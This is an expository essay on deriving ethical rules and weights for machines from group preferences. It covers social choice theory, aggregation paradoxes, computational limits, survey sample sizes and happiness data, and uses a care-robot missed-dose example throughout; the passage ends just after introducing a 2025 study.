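# Computing ethical rules for machines from the preferences of large groups: what data it takes

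## From individual preferences to a rule a machine can follow

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. The choices involved can be ordinary. A robot in a care home has to decide how often to remind a resident to take a pill, and a driverless car has to balance its passengers' time against fuel use and air pollution when it picks a speed. Somebody has to supply the standard for these choices.

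One proposal is to base a machine's ethics on what the public prefers. Researchers would ask a large group of people for their preferences, combine the answers by a stated method into a *collective preference* (what the group as a whole prefers), and build the result into the machine as either an ethical rule or an ethical weight. An *ethical rule* is a general instruction about what a machine may, must or must not do, fixed before a case arises. An *ethical weight* is a number that sets how much one moral consideration counts against others in the machine's choice.

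In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) names the idea after social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many views into one decision. The main argument for it is that fairness requires giving people a say in what affects them, and a few programmers have no special claim to impose their morals on everyone else. Baum adds that designers may want to avoid doing moral philosophy themselves, and that a crowd may judge better than one person. He points out that these two motives are in tension, because calling the crowd's judgment "better" requires a standard that the crowd itself cannot supply.

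Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* defends the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences, partly on the practical ground that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalize. These preferences can concern only a person's own life. A survey can also ask people what they think is right for strangers, and their answers may differ from what they want for themselves. For example, a patient may want his own records kept private and still think hospitals in general should share more.

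*What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (Rzepka and Araki, 2005) presented an early version of the proposal, which was to search the web for what people had considered acceptable and apply statistics to the findings. This method was cheap, but it left the choice of population to chance, since it would include only the views of people who happened to have written something online.

### Arithmetic and experts

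The public would replace two older sources of guidance, one of which is direct calculation in each case. Hedonistic act utilitarianism, which goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, holds that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. It seems the easiest ethical theory to program, and *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program that follows it, called JEREMY.

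The user of JEREMY types in a possible action and the name of a person whom it affects. The user then picks one of five levels, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three likelihoods. The program turns the levels into 2, 1, 0, –1 or –2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies each pair, and adds up the products for everyone the action affects. Suppose an outing is very likely to be somewhat pleasurable for two residents, and a third might, though it is not very likely, find it very displeasurable. The total is 0.8 + 0.8 – 0.4 = 1.2, and the outing wins if no other action scores higher. The Andersons also gave the calculation in a fuller form, with duration as a third factor:

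total net pleasure = sum over all persons of (intensity × duration × probability)

A pocket calculator could do this calculation, but the hard part is producing the input, and the program doesn't help with that. A human has to guess how much each person will enjoy each action and how likely that is, so ten people and five possible actions require a hundred estimates, or a hundred and fifty with duration. The programmers also decided that "very pleasurable" counts exactly twice as much as "somewhat pleasurable". Each new case needs a completely new set of estimates.

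Anderson and colleagues had a different reason for giving up the theory. Most ethicists think it permits too much, such as killing one person to save five. They turned to the second source, expert judgement. They took a medical dilemma in which a patient refuses treatment and the health worker must decide whether to accept this or try again. They scored each option on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The dilemma had 18 possible cases. A learning program took four on which ethicists agreed and derived a principle that also covered the other 14. *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' popular account in Scientific American, describes how they then put such a principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients about medication and e-mails an overseer when a refusal becomes dangerous. Here too someone supplies numbers. The overseer, typically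 a physician, enters the greatest harm that a missed dose could do, the greatest good the drug could bring, and how long the harm would take to arrive and the good to be lost.

This method works only where the experts agree. The Andersons accept this limit and hold that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. Advocates of collective preferences want an answer for some of those cases too.

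### The steps

Someone first has to choose whose preferences count, which Seth Baum calls the question of standing. Leaving out children under 15 excludes about a quarter of humanity. A driverless car that learns its speed from its occupants ignores the preferences of the people who breathe its exhaust, and he cites a study in which the programming of such cars changed their energy efficiency per mile by 13%. Sometimes, though, the right population may be one person. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) describe someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants a phone that blocks it. Averaging that user's preferences with those of millions of others would override a decision that is the user's to make, and they extend the point to household robots.

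Researchers must then decide what to ask about. If a care robot's patient has skipped a dose, for example, they can ask about an act (should the robot tell the doctor this time?), a rule (may a care robot ever tell a doctor against the patient's wish?), an outcome (which is worse, a relapse or a breach of confidence?) or a weight (out of 100 points, how many for safety and how many for privacy?). People find acts easy to picture, but each answer covers only one case. A rule covers thousands of cases, most of which the respondent has not thought of. If people judge outcomes, the machine must still predict which act leads to which outcome. Weights are the most compact of the four, and questions about them are probably the hardest to answer sensibly.

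Researchers collect people's *preferences*, meaning their rankings of one thing above another. *Ordinal data* give only the ranking, and researchers usually collect them through *pairwise comparisons*, questions that ask which of two options is better. *Cardinal data* also give the strength of the preference, as when someone rates one option 9 and another 4. The method of collection can change the answer. Seth Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from watching her drive will speed, but one that asks her how she ought to drive will not. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh future gains and losses against present ones. The discount rates ranged from –6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing, and much of the spread seems to come from differences in the studies' procedures.

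No survey can cover every situation. If a case has ten features that may each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations. So researchers fit a model to the answers they have, commonly a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number representing how strongly a person prefers it. The simplest kind, an additive function, multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results, so ten features need ten weights. This assumes that the features do not interact, but Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) warn in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* that in practice they usually do. Some models allow for interactions, but ten features make 45 pairs, and each additional term takes more answers to estimate.

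An *aggregation rule* then turns the many preferences into one result, by a sum, an average or a vote. With ordinal data, a majority vote can fail even with three people. Suppose one ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preference runs in a circle. Strength of preference can break the circle, but the survey must then collect cardinal data, and somebody must make an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. Some people hold values that they refuse to trade at all, and a sum cannot weigh the values of two such people on opposite sides. The objection that no machine could do the calculation rests on proofs that every aggregation rule has some such defect and that some rules take too long to compute.

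The machine still needs an instruction it can carry out. Greene and colleagues observe that a machine can follow "don't kill" only if it can recognise which movements would amount to killing in its situation. A rule may also lead to a clearly unacceptable result in some cases, or fail to cover them. Greene and colleagues also doubt that preferences should settle everything, since a group can prefer something unethical. They would build some principles into the system as hard constraints that the group's combined preferences cannot override.

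Last, someone has to keep the rule up to date, because drugs and opinions change and a rule based on an old survey still reflects old opinions. A new survey may also ask the public to revise the procedure, but the machine cannot choose the first procedure itself. Seth Baum compares this with voting rights in the United States, where women gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### Combining considerations and combining people

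Baum and Slavkovik distinguish two kinds of aggregation. Moral aggregation, which a person can do alone, combines the considerations that bear on a choice, such as harm, rights and promises, into a single assessment of each option. Social aggregation combines the judgements of different people.

One example is a moderation system that must decide whether to remove a news post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture shows a naked child, is in the public domain and has great historical importance. Removing the post scores a plus on protecting children and a minus on history. Leaving it up scores a minus on protecting children, a plus on public access and a plus on history. If the system counts pluses, leaving the post up wins by two to one. If it considers only the most decisive factor for each option, which is history for removal and protecting children for leaving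 it up, both options get a minus and tie. If any minus vetoes an option, both are ruled out. Even if a million respondents agreed on every plus and minus, their answers would not settle which of these three methods to use.

Their main claim is therefore that social aggregation cannot replace moral aggregation and only moves it somewhere less visible. This seems right, though how much of it moves depends on what the public is asked. If a survey asks people for weights, the public does one part of the moral aggregation by setting their size. The designer still chooses the list of considerations and the formula, unless the survey asks about those too.

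### A care robot and a missed dose

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate both operations. A patient has skipped a dose and asks the robot not to tell the doctor. The designer scores each option from 0 to 1 on two considerations.

| Option | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the doctor | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Keep quiet | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Let *w* be the ethical weight on safety, and 1 – *w* the weight on privacy. Moral aggregation by weighted sum gives:

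tell: 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 – *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*

keep quiet: 0.3*w* + 1.0(1 – *w*) = 1 – 0.7*w*

The two are equal when 1.4*w* = 0.8, or when *w* is about 0.57. Below that the robot keeps quiet, and above it the robot tells. For a milder drug, where silence still leaves safety at 0.7, the threshold is 0.8. Ordinal answers can yield a weight in this way. If the model and the scores are right, someone who would have the robot tell in the first case and keep quiet in the second must put a weight between 0.57 and 0.8 on safety. More cases would narrow the range.

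The next step is social aggregation, where the same data can lead to different decisions depending on the method. Five people put weights of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 on safety. Their average is 0.64, so the robot tells. The median, or middle answer, is 0.5, so the robot keeps quiet. A straight vote on the case also favors silence, three to two.

If the designers settle on the average, they can write a rule in advance. When telling the doctor would lower privacy by 0.8, the robot tells the doctor if silence would lower safety by more than 0.45. The rule also covers drugs that nobody asked the five about, but it has the faults of a weighted sum. If a group gave safety a weight of only 0.3, the robot would keep quiet even if silence lowered safety from 1 to 0. Anderson and colleagues rejected simple linear weights as too crude to capture how duties relate, and a designer who agrees could add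 a fixed limit on harm outside the sum.

The survey has to be more accurate in some cases than in others. The average of 0.64 is only 0.07 above the first drug's switching point of 0.57, so an error of 0.1 in the survey could reverse what the robot does. The same error would not change what it does about the milder drug, because the average is 0.16 below that drug's switching point of 0.8.

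## The objection that no machine could do the calculation

The care robot's rule came from five people, one weight and two options. A rule for a whole country would need far more of each, and a common objection is that no machine could do the calculation. This objection combines four claims: that there is no time to calculate before acting, that nobody can ask everyone, that different people's preferences have no common scale, and that a large group may have no coherent preference to find. These claims need separate answers, because a faster computer would help with the shortage of time but not with a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

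### No time before acting

The complaint about time is nearly as old as utilitarianism. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham listed seven things to estimate for a pleasure or pain: its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, its chance of leading to more of the same kind, its chance of leading to the opposite kind, and the number of people it reaches. Someone deciding whether to tell a lie would have to estimate all seven for every option and everyone involved. Bentham expected people to keep the list in mind, but not to go through all of it before each moral judgement.

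Mill (1861), in *What Utilitarianism Is*, gave what is still the standard reply. He compared the objection to saying that nobody can live by Christianity because there is no time to read the whole Bible before each decision. He argued that people have had "the whole past duration of the human species" to learn what actions tend to do. They already know that theft and murder make people miserable, and they teach this to children as rules. Similarly, navigation rests on astronomy, but sailors go to sea with the Nautical Almanac already calculated. Mill thought that people could keep improving the rules indefinitely, and that they should appeal directly to the principle of happiness only when two rules conflict.

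The English philosopher R. M. Hare worked out this division of labor in more detail. His lecture *Moral Conflicts* (1978) discusses situations where duties seem to clash, and his book *Moral Thinking* (1981) separates two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules they have learned. At the critical level, they compare consequences and decide which rules to have. Hare illustrated the two levels with imaginary extremes. The "archangel" knows everything, thinks instantly and has no bias towards himself or his friends, so he needs no rules. The "prole" cannot think critically and has only rules. According to *R.M. Hare*, a profile on an Oxford website, real people need both kinds of thinking and are not very good at the critical kind.

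Bauer (2020), in *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a machine with Hare's two levels. It starts with rules, some general and some specific to its job, and follows them wherever they determine what to do. When the rules don't, and the machine has enough time and information, a utility calculator works out which action would produce the most happiness. The machine can then build a new rule from the result. Lucas and Comstock proposed the opposite order in 2015, with the machine calculating first and using rules when time runs short. Bauer's order seems better for a care robot, because most of the robot's cases will repeat and a doctor can read the rules before it starts work.

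The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to two-level systems in general because he thinks people would lose confidence in rules if a calculator could step in whenever two of them conflicted. Bauer expects the opposite, since people would know the machine had a definite way to resolve a conflict. Researchers could test with patients which effect occurs. Hare's division into two levels also reflects human weaknesses, which a machine may not share. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents* argues that the right procedure depends on the agent's abilities, so some machines should decide differently from people. A machine that predicted consequences quickly and well could rely less on rules.

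When ethical rules are computed from collective preferences, a survey takes the place of the human experience that Mill relied on. Researchers can spend two years collecting answers and another month fitting a model. The robot then only has to apply the model, which in the missed-dose case takes four multiplications, two additions and a comparison.

### What no computer can do

Some calculations take too long even when done in advance. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how the number of steps in a moral calculation grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube, and intractable if it grows faster, for example by doubling with every item added.

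Stenseke begins with a machine that already knows how good the outcome of every action would be. This machine can easily find the best of *n* actions, which takes about *n* steps, or *n* times the number of kinds of value if each outcome has several that add up. Choosing the best plan of one or two actions is also easy and takes about *n*² steps.

The calculation becomes difficult when a plan can contain any number of actions, and when actions together can be better or worse than the sum of their separate effects. A care robot might remind a patient about a pill, phone her daughter and lock the front door. Each action might be harmless alone, but all three together might frighten the patient. To account for such effects, the machine has to check all 2ⁿ – 1 combinations of *n* possible actions. If the order of the actions also matters, the number grows roughly as fast as *n* factorial (1 ×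 2 × 3 and so on up to *n*).

| Possible actions | Plans if order does not matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10³² |

A machine that checked a billion plans a second would need 13 days for 50 possible actions, even ignoring order, and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, which is the right figure for one plan a second.)

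Real machines also have to predict outcomes. A widely used tool for this is the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Finding the exact probability of an event in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to a guaranteed accuracy. A fast general method for either task would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found any. When a machine has incomplete information and must plan for an unlimited future, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case, however long it runs. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

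Approximation can make many of these calculations feasible, though usually only for problems with a convenient structure. In a chain where each event depends only on the one before it, even the exact calculation is quick. Other networks allow good approximations in reasonable time if none of the probabilities is extremely close to zero. But a simplified network may leave out a real cause, such as a second drug that makes the missed dose dangerous. Approximation also raises an ethical problem, because someone must decide how far from the best answer is acceptable. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation reaches only 50.

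Rules save the machine time, but Stenseke points out that somebody still has to work them out. People may also keep a rule because it has worked well enough so far, and never discover that another would have worked better. He calls this "optimistic conservatism", and it also applies to Mill's almanac.

These results are a weaker objection to using collective preferences than they seem. They describe the worst case, but a robot with four possible actions has only 15 combinations to check. The hardest parts are prediction and planning, which are just as hard for a machine that maximizes profit or parcels delivered. Combining the preferences is usually quick, since averaging a million people's weights takes about a million additions.

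Some aggregation rules, however, are hard to compute. Kemeny's rule looks for the group ranking that disagrees least with the individual rankings, counting disagreements pair by pair. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding this ranking is NP-hard. With ten options there are 3,628,800 possible rankings, which a computer can check, but with thirty there are more than 10³². Designers can choose a different rule, accept an approximate ranking, or let the computer run for weeks, since the answer isn't needed urgently.

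### Asking everyone

Researchers don't need to ask everyone, because a random sample is enough. If they ask *n* people a yes-or-no question and a share *p* say yes, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 – *p*) / *n*)

The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so researchers plan for *p* = 0.5. A margin of 3 percentage points then requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03² people, or about 1,067. The formula does not include the size of the population, so the same number works for Iceland and for India. A very small population needs slightly fewer, about 964 for a town of 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

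The care robot may not need that much precision, since the average weight on safety was 0.07 above the first drug's switching point. If the public's weights vary about as much as those of the five people in the example, a random sample of 46 people would give a margin of error of 0.07, equal to that gap. A sample of 1,067 would give a margin of about 0.015.

This margin covers only chance error in who is drawn. It assumes that the people drawn answer the question and understand it. If the people who care most about privacy refuse to take part in surveys, a larger sample will still underrepresent them. Millions of answers collected from whoever visits a website can therefore be less accurate than a random sample of a thousand people.

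The survey has to be large mainly because there are so many questions. With 100 possible rules, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to compare, which takes about 5.3 million answers at 1,067 per pair. If each person compares 50 pairs, the survey needs about 106,000 people. Even then, roughly 250 of the 4,950 confidence intervals would miss the true figure, because 95% confidence allows for one miss in twenty.

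Measuring subgroups separately requires surveying more people. Separate results for 20 regions, each with a margin of error of 3 points, require 21,340 people for a single question. An ordinary national sample of 1,067 includes about 53 people from a minority that makes up 5% of the population, and the margin for that group is 13 points.

This is why researchers usually fit a model with a few weights and ask about only some of the pairs. With ten features, they have ten numbers to estimate instead of 4,950, and every answer helps estimate them. A few thousand people might then be enough. But if the features interact in ways the model leaves out, the model will be wrong about some of the rules nobody asked about. Researchers can check for this by setting some answers aside and testing whether the model predicts them.

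### A common scale

The economist Lionel Robbins raised a problem that larger samples don't solve. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he argued that we can observe which of two things a person chooses, but not whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. In 1938 he retold a story about an official in India who explained to a Brahmin the principle that everyone's happiness counts equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy for this view but could not see how to refute it by a scientific test.

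The difficulty remains even with cardinal data. Researchers can measure how strongly one person prefers things by asking about gambles. They give the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. If a patient is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a 70% chance of the best one (with a 30% chance of the worst), the middling outcome gets 0.7. But the choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, just as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all of one person's numbers doesn't change the choices they predict.

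The choice of scale can change the result of a sum. Suppose a new rule would give Ana a gain of 10 on her scale and Ben a loss of 6 on his. The sum is 4, which favors the rule. Doubling all of Ben's numbers would describe his choices equally well, but his loss would then be 12 and the sum would be -2, which counts against the rule.

In 1955 John Harsanyi, another economist, proved a theorem that shows how much of this problem logic can solve. He made three assumptions:

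- Each person's preferences among gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility. Among other things, if someone prefers one prospect to another, mixing the same chance of a third into both must not reverse the preference.
- The group's preferences obey the same axioms.
- If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

From these it follows that the group's utility, *W*, is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, apart from a constant:

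*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ

In outline, the proof starts from the last assumption, which implies that the group's number for a prospect can depend only on the individuals' numbers for it. If a coin toss decides between two prospects, each person's number for the toss is the average of their numbers for the two prospects, and the group's number is the average of its own two. The formula that gives the group's number from the individuals' numbers must therefore always turn averages into averages, so it has to be a weighted sum. If we also assume that the group prefers anything that some people prefer and nobody opposes, every weight can be positive.

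Harsanyi's theorem gives designers a formula but doesn't set its weights, the *a*'s, and choosing them requires the interpersonal comparison that worried Robbins. A common solution is to score each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, then weight everyone equally. This is not as neutral as it sounds, because it gives someone who hardly cares which rule wins as much influence as someone whose life depends on it.

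People have also attacked the assumptions. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group should sometimes care about fair chances. If a group is indifferent about which of two equally sick patients gets the only kidney, the axioms make it indifferent between choosing either patient and tossing a coin, but many people think the coin is fairer. Amartya Sen objected that numbers based on gambles partly measure a person's attitude to risk, so their sum may not measure how well people's lives go. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and members of the public will disagree about how likely a missed pill is to cause a relapse. Designers can deal with this by letting doctors supply the probabilities and asking the public only about the outcomes.

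Sen showed in 1970 that a rough comparison is often enough. In the example, the rule wins unless one unit on Ben's scale is worth more than 10/6, or about 1.67, units on Ana's. Anyone who thinks Ben's unit is worth between half and one and a half of Ana's can approve the rule without choosing an exact figure. Researchers could report this threshold with their results. The lack of a common scale would then leave only the close cases undecided. Choosing a reasonable range is still an ethical judgement, and the Brahmin would not have accepted this one.

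### A coherent answer

A group may also have no preference to measure. The three people whose majority preferences ran from A to B to C and back to A each have a sensible ranking, but together they are an example of a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. In a large group where every ranking is equally likely, there is about a 9% chance that no option beats all the others when there are three options, and about a 25% chance when there are five. Real opinions tend to cluster, so these cycles are probably rarer in practice.

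Changing the voting rule does not make the problem go away. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered procedures that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, and asked for four things:

- The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always produces a complete group ranking with no circles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the individuals rank A and B against each other.
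- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite group of two or more people, no procedure meets all four conditions. Majority voting on each pair fails because of cycles. The Borda count avoids cycles by giving two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, but it breaks the condition about A and B. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If those two people change their ranking to B, A, C, then A wins with 8 points to B's 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

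Arrow's impossibility result covers procedures that use only rankings, so cardinal data can avoid it. Suppose that people rate each option from 0 to 10 and that a 7 means the same thing from everyone. Adding up the ratings then satisfies conditions corresponding to Arrow's. The order of A and B depends only on their own ratings, nobody is a dictator, and the totals cannot form a cycle because they are ordinary numbers. The shared meaning of the ratings is essential, because Sen proved that the impossibility returns if the researchers know how strongly each person prefers things but cannot compare one person with another. People must also keep their scales fixed. Otherwise, someone who rates A at 10 and B at 5 might raise B to 9 after hearing about a terrible option C.

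Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, also thinks that Arrow's constraints need not apply to AI systems. He includes among them the requirement that people have no reason to misreport their preferences, but that belongs to a separate theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. Misreporting is still a problem with ratings, because someone who slightly prefers A to B can give B a zero to help A win.

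A survey that asks about a single number can also avoid this problem. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles if the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favorite point. An ethical weight on safety could easily meet this condition. Among the five people in the care-robot example, the median weight of 0.5 would beat any other weight in a majority vote. The guarantee would not hold if they voted on two or more weights at once.

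### What rankings leave out

Even when rankings produce a clear winner, it may be the wrong one. Suppose that 51 people mildly prefer rule A, valuing it at 0.6 and rule B at 0.4. Another 49 strongly prefer B, and value it at 1 and A at 0. The majority chooses A. If we can compare these numbers between people, the total welfare is:

A: 51 × 0.6 + 49 × 0 = 30.6

B: 51 × 0.4 + 49 × 1 = 69.4

B would have produced more than twice as much welfare. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the term *distortion* for this kind of loss in 2006. To calculate it, they divide the highest total welfare available by the total welfare of the option the voting rule chooses, and take the largest ratio consistent with the rankings.

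In this example the ratio is about 2.3. It would rise to about 2.9 if the 51 were almost indifferent and everyone's two numbers still had to add up to 1. Without some limit of this kind, the ratio could be arbitrarily large, because the rankings put no limit on how much the 49 might care. When each person's values add up to 1, the worst ratio also grows with the square of the number of options, even under the best rule that doesn't use chance. These are worst cases, and an average case may be much milder. Training language models on pairwise comparisons can lose welfare in the same way.

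Asking everyone whether their preference is slight or strong can help a lot. In this example, B wins as long as a strong preference counts for more than 51/49 (about 1.04) times as much as a slight one, so researchers don't need an exact ratio. Some people will still think A should win because more people want it. They reject the sum of welfare as the standard, so measuring the 49 people's feelings better would not change their minds.

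### Conflicts within one person's values

Eckersley argues that incoherence can arise within one person's ethics as well as from disagreement between people. His examples come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems in this field, each showing that a handful of attractive principles cannot all be satisfied together.

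One of them works as follows. Suppose that a million people all have a very high level of welfare, say 100.

1. Raise all of them to 101, and add a huge number of people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. This does not make things worse, because the original people gain and the new people have lives worth living.
2. Now share the welfare equally, with everyone at level 2. If step 1 added enough people, the second principle holds that this equal population is at least as good as the unequal one.
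3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.
4. The last principle holds that some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, with very low welfare. If the original million are such a population, they are at least as good as the huge population at level 3.

The first three steps imply that the huge population is better than the original million, and the fourth implies that it is not. Even a single voter who accepts all four principles therefore has circular preferences.

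Eckersley uses such results to argue against fixed objective functions, which are formulas that give every outcome a score for a machine to maximize. Any such formula puts all outcomes in a single order, so it must violate at least one of the principles, even if it is learned from people. People may approve every step when researchers show them the steps as separate pairs. A model that turns their answers into a single score will then have to contradict some of those answers, however many people the researchers ask.

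He proposes making the machine's objective uncertain instead. The machine could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. He proves that at least two of the steps in a circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, it could be worked out from the others. Or the machine could assign a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ordering breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 100%, which means at least one must be 25% or more. One decision rule he suggests is to take the action most likely to be best if its probability is clearly higher than the others', and otherwise to ask a human. A care robot could also ask a human when its weights are close to a point where its choice would switch.

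It is less clear how many machines this affects. A care robot deciding whether to tell a doctor about a missed dose is not choosing how many people will exist. Eckersley replies that systems that allocate doctors' time, tests and money already trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility. He also expects similar conflicts between goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and mentions existing impossibility results about fairness in risk scores. This expectation seems plausible but is a conjecture. Arrhenius's theorem gives no reason to reject a weighted sum when the rule leaves the population unchanged.

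Of the four claims, the one about asking everyone is about data. Random sampling answers it, although the cost rises quickly with the number of questions. The claim about the shortage of time is about computation. Working out the rules in advance mostly solves this for preferences, but the machine must still predict what its actions will do. The other two claims are partly about data and partly about ethics. Both problems get easier when people report how strongly they prefer something, but someone must still decide how to compare Ana's gain with Ben's loss, and which principle to give up when people hold several that conflict.

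## National happiness surveys as a source of weights

For years, national statistics offices have asked large samples of people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and economists already use the answers to compare policies. A designer could also use them to set ethical weights. If safety raised people's ratings twice as much as privacy did, the care robot would give safety twice the weight.

### What the surveys record

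In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has included four questions about well-being in its Annual Population Survey since 2011. To measure *life satisfaction*, interviewers ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" and people answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Interviewers also ask how worthwhile people find the things they do, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. ONS's *Personal well-being in the UK QMI* (2025), a guide to the quality of the data, gives the sample size as about 90,000 people a year, or 20,000 a quarter. The four questions take about a minute and a half, and about 1% of people skip any given question.

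ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) gives the latest figures. Mean life satisfaction was 7.5 in the first quarter of 2026, and 5.0% of adults gave a low rating, from 0 to 4. The mean was 7.3 in the same quarter of 2021, during the pandemic, and 7.7 in 2019. In the last quarter of 2025, 3.9% of adults gave a low rating for how worthwhile their activities felt, 8.1% gave a low rating for how happy they felt the day before, and 23.6% reported high anxiety.

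With 20,000 answers, random error is small. The margin on the 5.0% would be about 0.3 percentage points if the sample were a simple random one. A bigger problem is that the survey leaves out people in care homes and other communal establishments, so a designer who took weights from it for a care-home robot would have no answers from the robot's patients. Fewer people also respond now. In October 2024 ONS downgraded the figures to "official statistics in development", and it has paused its annual bulletin.

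The Gallup World Poll covers more than 100,000 people in about 140 countries each year, with roughly 1,000 in most countries. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder running from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they are on. The annual World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answer over three years, which reduces random error. Gallup's summary of the 2026 ranking lists Costa Rica fourth, the highest place a Latin American country has reached. The United States came 23rd and the UK 29th, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026*.

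Bhutan takes a different approach. For its Gross National Happiness Index, interviewers put 152 questions to 11,052 people in 2022, as the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies records. Researchers then check whether each person has enough of 33 things, grouped into nine equally weighted domains that include health, time use, culture and good governance. A person counts as happy with enough in at least 66% of the weighted indicators, whatever their mood. OPHI's *Gross National Happiness*, a guide from an Oxford research center on poverty, explains how the index combines people:

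index = share who are happy + share not yet happy × their average sufficiency

In 2022, 48.1% were happy. The other 51.9% had enough in about 58% of the indicators on average, so the index came to 0.481 + 0.519 × 0.58, or about 0.78. Once someone has enough in 66% of the indicators, further improvements in that person's life don't change the index.

The index's designers chose the Bhutanese weights, giving every domain equal importance and counting objective indicators more heavily than people's own reports. The World Happiness Report avoids such indices because their weights reflect the interests of the team that builds them. It uses a single question instead, so that people can decide what matters. ONS similarly advises against combining its four questions. A designer who wants one number must therefore choose one question or find weights elsewhere.

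### From ratings to weights

Economists can get weights from a single life satisfaction rating per person by fitting a formula that predicts the rating from income, health and other circumstances. The size of each term shows how many rating points go with that circumstance. The World Happiness Report uses six factors, including income, healthy life expectancy and having someone to count on, which together account for more than three-quarters of the variation in average ratings across countries and years.

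A designer could do the same for the care robot. Suppose that, other things being equal, patients who feel safe rate their lives 0.8 points higher than those who don't, and patients who feel their records are private rate theirs 0.4 points higher. The weight on safety would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. That is above the first drug's switching point of 0.57, so the robot would tell the doctor about the missed dose.

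These numbers might reflect correlations rather than effects. The report's researchers warn of this problem with their own six factors. For example, healthy people tend to be happier, but happier people also tend to become healthier. An experiment could separate the two, but a machine's effect on a whole life is usually small, so it would need many participants. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers need about 6,300 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points.

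Even with a perfect experiment, happiness surveys would measure how people's lives are going, not which rule they think a machine should follow. Suppose the robot tells the doctor and the patient never finds out. His life satisfaction doesn't fall, so a weight based on satisfaction does not count the breach of confidence as a harm. If researchers had asked him about the rule, he might have rejected it. People may also care about how satisfaction is distributed among strangers, which their ratings of their own lives cannot show.

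The usual calculation nevertheless rests on an assumption about distribution. Some economists count policy benefits in WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. HM Treasury guidance from 2021 values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices. A one-point gain counts the same whether it takes someone from 2 to 3 or from 8 to 9. This is Bentham's sum with life satisfaction in place of pleasure, and researchers can test whether the public agrees with it.

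### Gambles with life satisfaction

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on 300 people in the UK for *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. They analyzed 297 responses after losing three to dropped connections.

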